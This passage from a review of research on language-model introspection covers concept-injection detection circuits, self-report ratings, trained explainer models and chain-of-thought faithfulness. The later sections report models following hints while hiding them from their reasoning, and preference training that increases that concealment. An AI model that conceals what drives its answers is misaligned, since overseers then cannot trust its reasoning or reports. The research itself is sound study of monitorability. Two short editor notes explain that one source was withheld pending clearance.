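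During these failures, "damn" and "failure" often appeared in the J-space too, as though Claude had recognised the lapse. But the researchers read these words from its activations, and Claude output only the copied sentence, so they aren't evidence that it could have reported the lapse.

Cleeremans and Jiménez can account for loading on demand, because they say that a person may fail to report a good representation while attending to something else. But this makes reporting depend in large part on attention. If a question or an instruction can move a concept into the J-space, the quality of the original representation can't alone determine whether the model can report it.

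### The current character and the previous one

After a model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool," its activations might represent both that the current character is cool and that the previous one is tall. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for such double representations in Qwen3-32B. They gave it 10,000 lists of eight characters. Each character was described in four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the activation at the end of every sentence, at layer 45 of 64.

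An ordinary linear probe would assume that a trait has the same direction wherever it appears. Their probe instead combines four linear classifiers:

trait scores for character *e* = α₁*W*₁*h* + α₂*W*₂*h* + α₃*W*₃*h* + α₄*W*₄*h*

Here *h* is the activation and each *W* is a separate classifier for the 15 traits. The weights α add up to 1 and depend on *h* and the character. Training determines which classifier the probe uses where.

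One classifier specialised in the character being described, and another in the character just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two formats "slots". The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It did worse on characters further back, except for the first in the list. The weights of the two classifiers were nearly uncorrelated (*r* = 0.11), so the slots use largely separate directions. The same slots appeared in conversations where a user and the model took turns describing characters.

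The researchers then tested which questions the model answers from each slot, using shorter lists.

| Question | Does the previous-character slot affect the answer? |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Yes |
| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Yes |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost not at all |
| What is the tall character called? | No |

The third question gives the clearest result. In these trials, nobody in the list was tall. The researchers took the activations on Bob's sentence from another run, in which Alice was tall, and patched them into this one. These activations contained the information that the character before Bob was tall, and nothing else in the model's representations of the list contained "tall". The model still answered as if nobody were tall. When the researchers patched the activations on Alice's sentence instead, the answer shifted towards "yes".

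Redundancy can't explain this failure, because the researchers added information that was available nowhere else in the list.

The slot still affects some of the model's answers. On the question about opposite traits, the model was more likely to report a conflict when the researchers steered the activations on Bob's trait so that the previous-character slot held the opposite trait. This happened when they changed the input to the MLP layers, but not when they changed the keys and values that attention reads. So the model can compare the previous character's trait with the current one's, but it doesn't look up that trait in this slot to answer a direct question.

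The previous-character slot is distinct enough for a probe to tell its traits apart. It is about as stable across positions as the current-character slot, since each holds a trait for the length of one description. It may be weaker, but strength is harder to judge because the probe's accuracy doesn't measure it and Bogdan and Lindsey didn't match the slots for size.

The limitation may also depend on the model. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which encourage a model to attach two facts to the single word "food". A second sentence reversed the roles for drinks, and the model had to answer questions such as what Bob prepares. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance. Even 75% accuracy would be weak evidence of success, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two facts and guessing the other. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had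 its own sentence.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on the difficult version. They may have learned to use the previous-character slot more flexibly or found a way around it.

### Words that need one more letter

Sometimes the poor quality of the information is the more natural explanation for a model's failure to report it. *Knowing Without Naming* tests whether six open models can produce a word from its definition, using 1,503 English and 903 Chinese items. A word counts as a failure if the model doesn't produce it in any of 21 attempts. The models could still pick most of these words from four options.

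In one case, Qwen2.5-72B was asked to name the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently. It answered "isolationism" all 21 times, although it chose "unilateralism" whenever that was among the options. It produced "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with "u", and in none of another 20 attempts without that hint. But when the researchers rejected its answer and asked whether the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it didn't know the word.

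Across all the failures that the researchers could classify clearly, the cue had a large effect:

| Cue | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 20 more attempts | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The results with the wrong cue show that not just any hint is enough. The correct letter raised production by 50.5 percentage points on 330 English failures that human annotators confirmed had only one right answer, so it did more than help the model choose among several acceptable answers.

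This resembles Cleeremans and Jiménez's account of poor representations, which affect behaviour only in combination with other cues. The representation of "unilateralism" may be too weak on its own to outweigh a close competitor, but the first letter rules that competitor out. In all six models and both languages, the cue also helped more often with words the model could recognise than with words it couldn't.

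A word that a model initially gives little probability can become likely after a cue. Suppose that, given only the definition, the model assigns a probability of 96% to "isolationism", 1% to "unilateralism", and 0.1% in total to all other words beginning with "u". The chance that "unilateralism" never appears in 21 attempts is 0.99²¹, or 81%. If the cue rules out every word that doesn't begin with "u", the probability of "unilateralism" rises to 1/1.1, or 91%.

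The calculation also shows why finding the word after the cue doesn't prove that the model had already retrieved it. The model could instead search for any real word that fits both the definition and the letter. One comparison counts against this explanation. In English, models reached the target 28.9 percentage points more often than another word that fitted the definition equally well, but this result rests on only 44 items, and there was no such difference in Chinese.

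The models' reports did little to distinguish these failures. When the researchers asked within the failed episode, the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue report were 1.06 times as high for words the model could recognise as for words it couldn't. The 95% interval ran from 0.75 to 1.50, so the reports might carry a modest signal or none.

### A feeling of knowing at chance

In research on human memory, a feeling of knowing is a person's sense that they would recognise an answer they haven't recalled. *Knowing Without Naming* asks models for a similar judgment. Before trying to produce a word, each model rated from 0 to 100 its confidence that it could pick the word out of four options. The researchers compared this rating with signals they computed from the model. They scored the rating and each signal by how well it separated failed from successful naming, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

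| Signal | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among sampled answers | 20 answers | Above chance, better than the probe |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being true | One answer and a second pass | Above chance, better than the probe |
| Probe on the model's activations | One pass, no output | Above chance |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | One pass, no output | Above chance |
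| Spoken rating from 0 to 100 | A short reply | 0.50–0.59 |

The computed signals ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so some were only slightly better than chance. The first two have an unfair advantage over the rating because they use answers the model has already given. But the rating also did worse than the two signals that need only a single pass, which is a fairer comparison.

The test compares a rating of recognition with a score for naming. Models recognise most of the words they fail to name, so a high rating before a failure could be correct. But this mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the yes-or-no question also concerned recognition, and the probability of "Yes" did predict naming. The model's output probabilities therefore contained some information that was missing from the number it wrote.

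A baseline that used only four features of an item's difficulty beat every Chinese probe. In both languages, the average failure rate of the other five models on the same item beat every probe. The probes may have detected that a word was hard, which an outsider could tell without looking inside the model, so the researchers treat the probe as a practical warning signal and not as evidence that the model has knowledge of its own state.

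The information that predicted failure was largely public, so the model's ratings may not have left out a private fact about retrieval. But the model could have used the public information too. Ratings based only on how obscure each word seemed should have beaten chance, and the model's ratings barely did.

None of the signals reliably predicted whether the model would recognise a word it had failed to name, with a partial exception in English. The rating scored 0.48–0.56 on this test. The failure to report is much less informative here, because the researchers had found little for the model to report.

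### Poor quality or the wrong format

The missing words fit the three-property account best. The model produces them when it gets a little more evidence, and they compete with words of similar meaning, so both strength and distinctiveness could matter. However, the researchers didn't measure strength or distinctiveness in the activations, and a model that searches for a word to fit the clues would behave in much the same way.

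The character slots are better evidence that format matters. A trait in the previous-character slot can affect a judgment about conflict but not the answer to "Is anyone tall?", though both questions are about the same list. If the trait were just poorly represented, both effects should have been weaker. Direct questions might need a stronger signal than comparisons do, as a defender of the three properties could argue, but then the strength a representation needs would depend on the process that reads it.

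Defenders could also define strength as influence on the process that produces reports. The language experiment would then pose no problem, because whatever guides the writing has no such influence and would count as weak. But the account would be circular, because any representation that a model failed to report would be weak by definition, so its weakness could not explain the failure.

Format can be measured without circularity by counting the network components that could read from a pattern or write to it, because this count doesn't depend on whether the model reports anything. In some parts of the network, Anthropic found about a hundred times as many such components for J-space patterns as for ordinary ones. The count could be added to the three properties and tested against them.

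Researchers could use the slots to distinguish between the two explanations. Bogdan and Lindsey patched in activations at their natural size when they asked the model whether anyone was tall. A follow-up experiment could instead amplify "the previous character is tall" in steps. If the model began to answer "yes" before its other abilities broke down, the original signal was probably too weak. If it still answered "no", but changed its answer when researchers wrote the same trait at the same strength along the current-character direction, the obstacle would be the signal's format.

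---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S2, the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. I noted after earlier sections that a tool had marked it "not to be used", under any address, and I found nothing in the new material lifting that restriction. I took the language experiment and the "think about" results from Anthropic's summary (S4), and the line-length result only from the sentence in your brief. So the section omits the paired-question results, the "ignore" wording, and the designs and figures for the language and line-length experiments. Is the paper cleared for use? If it is, I can add these and the material missing from earlier sections.

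## What turns an available representation into a statement

When researchers inject a concept into Gemma 3 27B and ask whether it detects a thought, the model has to drop its usual answer, "no", before it can name anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the circuit behind that first step. Because of this circuit, the model can answer "no" even when it could name the concept if required to try.

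### A default "no"

To find the parts of the network responsible for Gemma's detections, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of each layer after the injection, one at a time, with its average output from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of attention layers made little difference. Replacing that of the MLP at layer 45 lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component.

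They then used transcoders to split the MLPs' work into features, and found two kinds that matter.

- **Gate features** push the model towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection, and a strong injection suppresses them. Most are in layers 45 to 61.
- **Evidence carriers** become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. Each responds to its own preferred direction, and there are hundreds of thousands of them.

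Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal changes of topic. No small group of them is essential, but together they have a large effect. When the researchers reset all the carriers that feed the most influential gate, its activation roughly doubled.

In a simplified version of the circuit, one carrier measures how far the activations have moved in one direction, and another measures movement in the opposite direction. The gate starts at some level and drops by 2 for each point of carrier activity, but never below zero. The model outputs "no" unless the gate falls below 4.

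| Injection strength | Carrier activity | Gate starts at 10 | Gate starts at 7 | Gate starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 (no) | 7 (no) | 3 (yes) |
| 2 | 2 | 6 (no) | 3 (yes) | 0 (yes) |
| 4 | 4 | 2 (yes) | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |
| −4 | 4 | 2 (yes) | 0 (yes) | 0 (yes) |

Injections in opposite directions both produce a "yes", as some pairs did in Gemma. With the gate at 10, an injection of strength 2 activates a carrier, but the model still answers "no". Lowering the gate to 7 makes the model report this injection correctly without causing false alarms, but lowering it to 3 makes the model answer "yes" every time.

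As the researchers reset more of the 200 top-ranked real gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, which confirmed that the gates control the answer. When the researchers instead copied the gates' suppressed values into runs with no injection, the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials, so the state of the gates can produce a false claim. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "yes" had no such influence.

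Naming a concept depends much less on the gates than detecting it does. To test naming separately, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought about something, and let the model supply the word. Gemma named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time after they reset the gates. Naming was more successful when concepts were injected in later layers, whereas detection peaked in the middle of the network. A correct word in this test is weaker evidence of introspection than a detection, for the reason Lindsey illustrated with the word "love".

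Other models may use different circuits. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* describes a small set of attention heads that recurs in three model families, some acting as a gate and others as a router. In Gemma, no single attention head was critical. The tasks also differed, since a model that reports where an injection occurred has to use attention to carry information between positions.

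### Where the default comes from

Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on about 40% of trials with one. It did not default to answering "no", and its answers carried no information about whether an injection had occurred. The most influential gate also responded much less clearly to injections in this version.

Macar and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B to find the training stage at which detection appears. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, wasn't enough to produce it. Detection appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two replies. To find out what mattered in DPO, they trained the supervised checkpoint again in several ways.

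| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 points |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

The comparison between good and bad replies seems to matter much more than the subject of the replies, because models still learned to detect injections when any one area was left out of the training data, and when they were trained on any one area alone. The researchers didn't establish why a general preference for better replies should lead a model to detect injections.

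Models don't seem to need post-training for every kind of report about an injection. By the end of base training, OLMo 3 32B could usually identify which of nine sentences researchers had altered. A model can answer that question even if it doesn't reliably say "no" when there is no injection, because "no" isn't one of the options. Post-training may therefore have taught the models when to say they detect an injection, using a signal that was already there.

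The wording of the question also affects this default. Gemma made no false claims when the prompt understated how often injections occurred, or when it offered the model the chance to discuss a concept of its choice instead. The second result counts against the idea that the model says "yes" in order to mention a word it already tends to say. But false claims became more common when the prompt described injections as "on the tip of your tongue" or asked for a scene in which an AI reports its internal state.

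### Reading a denial

Removing the refusal direction made Gemma report far more injections, raising detection at strength 2 by 53 percentage points. Macar and colleagues suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this habit suppresses accurate reports as well as false ones. In a separate test, they trained models on pairs of replies, favouring those that affirmed having thoughts over those that denied it, and detection rose substantially.

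The share of trials in which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%, so about 37% of the added detections included the correct name, close to the 43% among the original detections.

But a lower threshold for saying "yes" could explain the improvement without any increase in the model's sensitivity. Suppose the model says "yes" when an internal signal crosses a threshold, and the signal is normally distributed, with a higher mean when there is an injection. The 63.8% detection rate and 7.3% false-alarm rate after the change imply that the two means are 1.8 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until the detection rate fell to its original 10.8% would reduce false alarms to about 0.1%, which could easily look like zero in an experiment.

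The other change was to add a trained bias vector to the output of one MLP layer on every trial. The researchers trained the vector on 400 concepts, with and without injections, and tested it on 100 others. At the best layer, it raised detection by 74.7 points and detection with correct naming by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. The vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about which concept is present, and the model must have already had that information. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when it has something to report.

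These rates determine how much a denial should change our minds. Suppose researchers inject a concept on half of the trials:

| Model | Chance of an injection after "no" | Chance of an injection after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma at strength 2 | 47% | Near 100% |
| Same, with the refusal direction removed | 28% | 90% |

At this strength, a "no" from the ordinary model tells us almost nothing, since it lowers the chance of an injection only from 50% to 47%. A "yes" is convincing because the model never said "yes" on trials without an injection, but it says "yes" so rarely that it also misses most injections.

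A model can also deny something when a contrary signal is visible late in the network. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, the "yes" signal reached a probability close to 100%, then shrank just before the model answered. Information about which concept was present fell at about the same depth, and two larger models showed a similar decline. A reading from a middle layer doesn't establish that the model suppressed a true answer, because the last layers may be weighing that signal against others, and the logit lens can misread states that those layers have yet to process.

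None of this shows that a model is wrong when it denies having a naturally occurring state. Researchers know the right answer in an injection experiment because they put the concept there. In an ordinary conversation, they can't tell from a denial alone whether the state is absent, the signal is too weak to suppress the gate, or the model has learned to deny states of that kind.

### Asking for a number

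A rating scale lets a model answer without choosing between "yes" and "no", and developers already use such scales to assess the welfare of their models. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi tested whether a model's ratings measure what it was asked to rate. They studied eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in 100 conversations of ten turns each.

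Researchers trained a probe for each of four states, which were wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To find the direction for wellbeing, for example, they compared a model's activations when told to act happy with its activations when told to act sad. Steering along these directions changed the models' replies as expected, according to another model that compared the replies without knowing which was which.

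After every turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation. The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, a model that gives 6 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30% has a rating of 6.3.

Over ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the corresponding probe readings fell. Even where ratings had a significant positive relationship with the probe reading from the preceding reply, that reading explained on average only 2.0% of their variation.

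The relationship was much closer when the researchers read the probe after the question, just before the model answered, with the figure rising to 13.6%. This was partly because the question itself changed the state. It moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the reading at the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the shift wasn't a reaction to being asked about feelings.

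A rating could therefore be faithful to a state that exists only because someone asked for the rating. Steering the activations along a probe's direction changed the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which supports a causal link. But after the question, the model is already computing the rating, so the probe may partly be detecting that rating, which would also explain why the relationship is closer then.

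The ratings also did not reliably distinguish the four states. A rating was most closely related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with 8 expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. In a more sensitive comparison, ratings matched their own probes over the others slightly more than chance would predict. The models' self-ratings were also nearly as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant".

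These results are consistent with a model forming a general impression of the conversation, to which activations along the probed directions contribute, and turning that impression into a number. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings weren't consistently more specific to the state in question. Martorell and Bianchi used one wording for each state and didn't let the models reason before answering, so a better procedure may exist. Anyone proposing one would need to show that it tracks the state before the question was asked.

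### Learning to describe features

Training might improve a model's poor reports, but accurate reports after training could come from a representation the model already had, one that the training created, or a good guess at what such reports usually contain. *Can LLMs Introspect?* warns that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task without revealing a general capacity.

Li and colleagues trained models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature's vector into the explaining model as if it were a word, and asked what kinds of input activate the feature. They took the correct answers from labels that other tools had produced for Llama's SAE features. The Llama model they studied stayed fixed, and the explainer was a separate copy of it or a different model.

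The first column of scores below measures how well descriptions of new SAE features matched the existing labels. The second uses whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, and measures how well another model could predict activity from the descriptions. Both are out of 100.

| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
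| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The trained model did better than copying the nearest label and handled activations unlike those it had trained on, so training taught it more than how to produce plausible descriptions. Before this training, the model could already describe whole activations fairly well when given five attempts, which suggests that training made an existing ability more reliable.

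Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen did, which Li and colleagues interpret as privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself. Performance seems to depend on whether the explainer represents information in a similar format. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 on SAE features when it had to learn from scratch how to translate the smaller model's vectors, and 74.1 when the researchers first aligned the two models' activations. A different model may therefore do worse partly because it receives the vectors in an unfamiliar format.

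That format also reduces the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the data, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, and Qwen reached 35%.

The researchers also trained explainer models to predict the effects of interventions on Qwen3-8B. In one task, the explainer had to predict how patching an activation would change Qwen3-8B's answer. In the other, Qwen3-8B received a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be.

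| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Patching, fully correct | Removing a hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The large gap on the hint task is weaker evidence of access to internal states than it looks, because a copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. Patching is a better test, and the advantage there was about ten points.

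Both tasks are limited by the method that supplied the answers. A label such as "city names" describes the inputs that activate a feature, so a model trained on such labels learns to report those inputs but not what the feature does.

### Learning to report an injection

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect a vector added only at the last token of the prompt. The training covered 500 concepts and included trials with no added vector, trials with random vectors, and trials in which the prompt suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

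| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there wasn't one. Qwen 2.5 7B shows that a small model can learn to name a very brief injection, but DeepSeek 7B did much worse with the same number of parameters, so size isn't the main limit.

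The models named concepts that weren't in the training data, so they can't have been giving a standard answer. Gemma 2 9B also named the injected concept in 89% of trials where the prompt suggested another one. Filling the context with text about a different concept lowered the figure to 70%, so the model still relied partly on what it had read.

However, the models learned a narrow skill. Rivera and Africa built vectors for the concepts in several other ways and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 91% of the vectors from one kind of probe, whose directions were similar to the training vectors. It detected only 1% of those from principal components, which had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the training vectors. It also ignored 94% of random vectors, though that is less surprising because the training data included them. Gemma had learned to recognise a family of directions and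 would miss many other changes to its activations.

To see what training had changed, the researchers followed the injected vectors through Gemma's later layers. The effects of different concepts began in different directions and gradually turned towards a shared direction, with their average cosine similarity to it rising from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41. A single linear formula predicted the effect at layer 41 well. Adding the predicted effect at that layer, without any earlier injection, made the model as likely to report a detection as a real injection did.

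A similar formula worked almost as well for the untrained model, but adding the effect it predicted to the trained model didn't trigger a detection. So an orderly signal was already passing through the untrained network, and training redirected it to where it could produce a report. This looks more like building a new connection to an existing representation than creating one.

The training had serious side effects. Gemma's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the changes at nine tenths of full size kept detection at 100% and raised the maths score to 33.2%. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's rate of helping with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%, which may be related to the conflict between refusing and reporting in Gemma 3.

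Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. When steered towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained models gave those answers more often than the originals did, partly because the originals more often produced garbled text. But the comparison shows that a model can correctly report an influence that still determines its answer.

Similar training can teach models to report states they otherwise never report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, training enabled a model to name its injected pain state without error. This shows that the information was available to a reporting process, but not that the untrained model had such a process and was withholding the information.

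The same uncertainty applies to reports of lasting tendencies. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method for training models to report behaviours they have learned, but does not settle whether the reports depend on privileged access.

### Reports that arrive after the skill

A model can also become better at reporting without being trained to report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. For example, it chose for Gregor Samsa between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other attributes. Each character had random weights for the five attributes, and these weights never appeared in the training data.

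The researchers gave the model new choices and inferred from its answers how heavily it weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report these weights. The table shows how closely the model's choices matched the intended weights, and how closely its reports matched its choices.

| Training step | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
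| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had most of the skill by step 1,000, but its reports became accurate later, improving sharply while its choices improved only a little. Because the weights were random and the model never trained on reports, it couldn't have learned to give plausible ones. So at step 1,000 it had representations that guided its choices but that it mostly couldn't describe.

Those representations seem to have moved between the two steps. Training altered each layer by adding a small set of weights, so the researchers could remove the changes layer by layer. At the later step, the model's choices and reports depended on changes about five or six layers earlier in the network than before. The researchers suggest that preferences have to be stored early enough for the layers that produce reports to use them.

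In a test on Qwen3-14B, the model learned to make the choices but didn't report them accurately when training could change all 40 layers. Its reports became much more accurate when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When only later layers could change, the correlation between reports and choices was around zero or negative. Forcing the model to store its preferences early therefore improved its reports, even though nothing else in the training encouraged accurate reports.

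This effect differs from the one in the injection study, where training gave an existing signal a new route to the output. Here, training created the preferences, and further training put them where an existing route could reach them. The strength of the preferences alone also does not easily explain the effect, because they already controlled most of the model's choices when its reports were poor.

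Choosing and reporting also shared more computation in models that reported their preferences accurately. For each of 32 new characters, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau trained two models that chose well, only one of which reported its preferences accurately. They estimated how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average cosine similarity between the two patterns of contributions was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both tasks depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, while choices depended most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

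The groups overlapped, so the measure can't reliably classify a single model. Within one model, the measure was only weakly correlated with how accurately the model reported each character's preferences (*r* = 0.20). A low score may also have a harmless cause, or it may come from a model that reports correctly for the wrong reasons.

The delay doesn't always occur. In Gemma 4, accurate reports either developed along with good choices or never developed. When Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though this test used a single training run. The model may have been able to work out the weights from a few hypothetical choices, which would give it a second way to report them accurately.

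### Changing the behaviour instead

Training can also make a model's descriptions match its behaviour by changing the behaviour. Suppose a model says it would refuse one request but not another, and in fact refuses both. Training could correct the description or teach the model to accept the second request. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat both kinds of change as forms of self-consistency. Either would make the description accurate, but only correcting the description would make the model better at reporting what it already does.

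Gurnee and colleagues' counterfactual reflection training lowered a model's score on a measure of dishonesty from 0.25 to 0.07. The scores alone don't show whether the model formed a new representation, an existing one gained influence, or the model learned what an honest answer looks like. Greater honesty also doesn't necessarily make a model's reports about itself more faithful. A model could stop misleading people about its work and still sincerely explain that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, even if it had computed the sum another way.

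---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S11, the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. According to my notes from earlier sections, a tool had marked it "not to be used" at any address, and nothing in the new material lifts that restriction. I left out how counterfactual reflection training works and the paper's follow-up tests, though both bear directly on your question about what the training changes. The two dishonesty scores come from your brief. If you confirm that the paper is cleared for use, I can add the missing material.

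## Which representations appear in a chain of thought

A chain of thought can carry part of the computation, unlike an explanation requested afterward, because each word the model writes becomes input for the words that follow. If a model multiplying 47 by 36 writes "47 × 30 = 1410", it no longer has to keep 1410 active internally, because attention can retrieve the number from the text. The line reports an intermediate result and supplies it to the rest of the calculation.

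In a 2025 study of Google's Gemini models, Emmons and colleagues distinguished reasoning text that carries out a computation from text that justifies an answer the model has already reached. A model that computes in its text has to write down what it will need later, but text that only justifies an answer can omit the real reason for it. One chain of thought can do both. Even a line that the computation needs may not explain how the model produced it. For example, a model could find 47 × 30 through parallel paths like those Haiku used for addition, then write the product without mentioning those paths.

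### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers often study this problem by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. They ask the question with and without the hint, and count the hint as used if the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives the example of a prompt in which a user suggests that a particular answer is correct. Models moved towards that answer and changed their reasoning to support it, without mentioning the suggestion.

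Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought included it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space. When reinforcement learning trained a model to exploit hints for reward, its chain of thought included them less than 2% of the time.

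More recent models vary widely in how often they acknowledge the hints they use. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 53.9% of hints in which a user suggested an answer and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

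These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but the gap alone is weak evidence of that because final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning.

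### Hints that take work to follow

If a model has to work out what a hint means, it may have to do so in writing. Emmons and colleagues tested this with two kinds of hint. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, and the complex hint gave a rule for calculating the wrong answer. Gemini models often followed the simple hint without mentioning it. They seldom followed the complex hint, and when they did, they often worked through it in their chain of thought.

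Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended the test to 11 models from six families. They used 60 difficult science questions per model, all of which the model could usually answer correctly without a hint. Their main measure is

concealed following = share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks that answer with no hint

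Suppose a model picks the hinted answer on 40% of questions, mentions the hint in half of those cases, and picks the same answer 5% of the time without a hint. Its score is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

With simple hints, scores ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, most models scored close to zero, and GPT-5.5 dropped to 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always reported doing so.

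A model may score low on complex hints because it can't work them out without writing, or because it is less willing to follow a hint after reasoning about it explicitly. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

How much written reasoning helps a model work out a hint depends on both the model and the task. For multi-digit multiplication, Opus 4.8 was at most 12 percentage points more accurate with reasoning than without it, while GPT-5.5 was 44 to 56 points more accurate. Most models could solve short deductive puzzles without writing anything, but gpt-oss-120b needed to write out its reasoning.

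Models mostly didn't conceal complex hints, even those they could work out without writing. For every combination of model and type of complex hint, the rate of following a hint without mentioning it was 30% or lower, even when written reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The need to reason in writing therefore doesn't fully explain why models mention complex hints. They may simply comment more on a rule that leads to an answer than on a stated answer.

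### Training and the habit of mentioning

Training affects whether a model follows a hint and whether it mentions the hint, sometimes in opposite directions. Dhoot and colleagues gave simple hints to four training checkpoints of OLMo-3. The model followed hints most often after supervised fine-tuning, when it was also most open about doing so. In many transcripts, it worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint conflicted with it, and described following the hint anyway.

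After direct preference optimization, the model followed fewer hints but concealed more of those it followed. It tended to argue for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own. Reinforcement learning further reduced how often the model followed hints but did not make it more open about following them.

In the injection experiments, by contrast, the same kind of preference training enabled a closely related OLMo model to report injected concepts. Preference training therefore doesn't make a model generally more or less likely to report influences on its answers. The tasks also differ in that a model is asked directly about an injected thought but isn't told to mention a hint when it solves a science problem.

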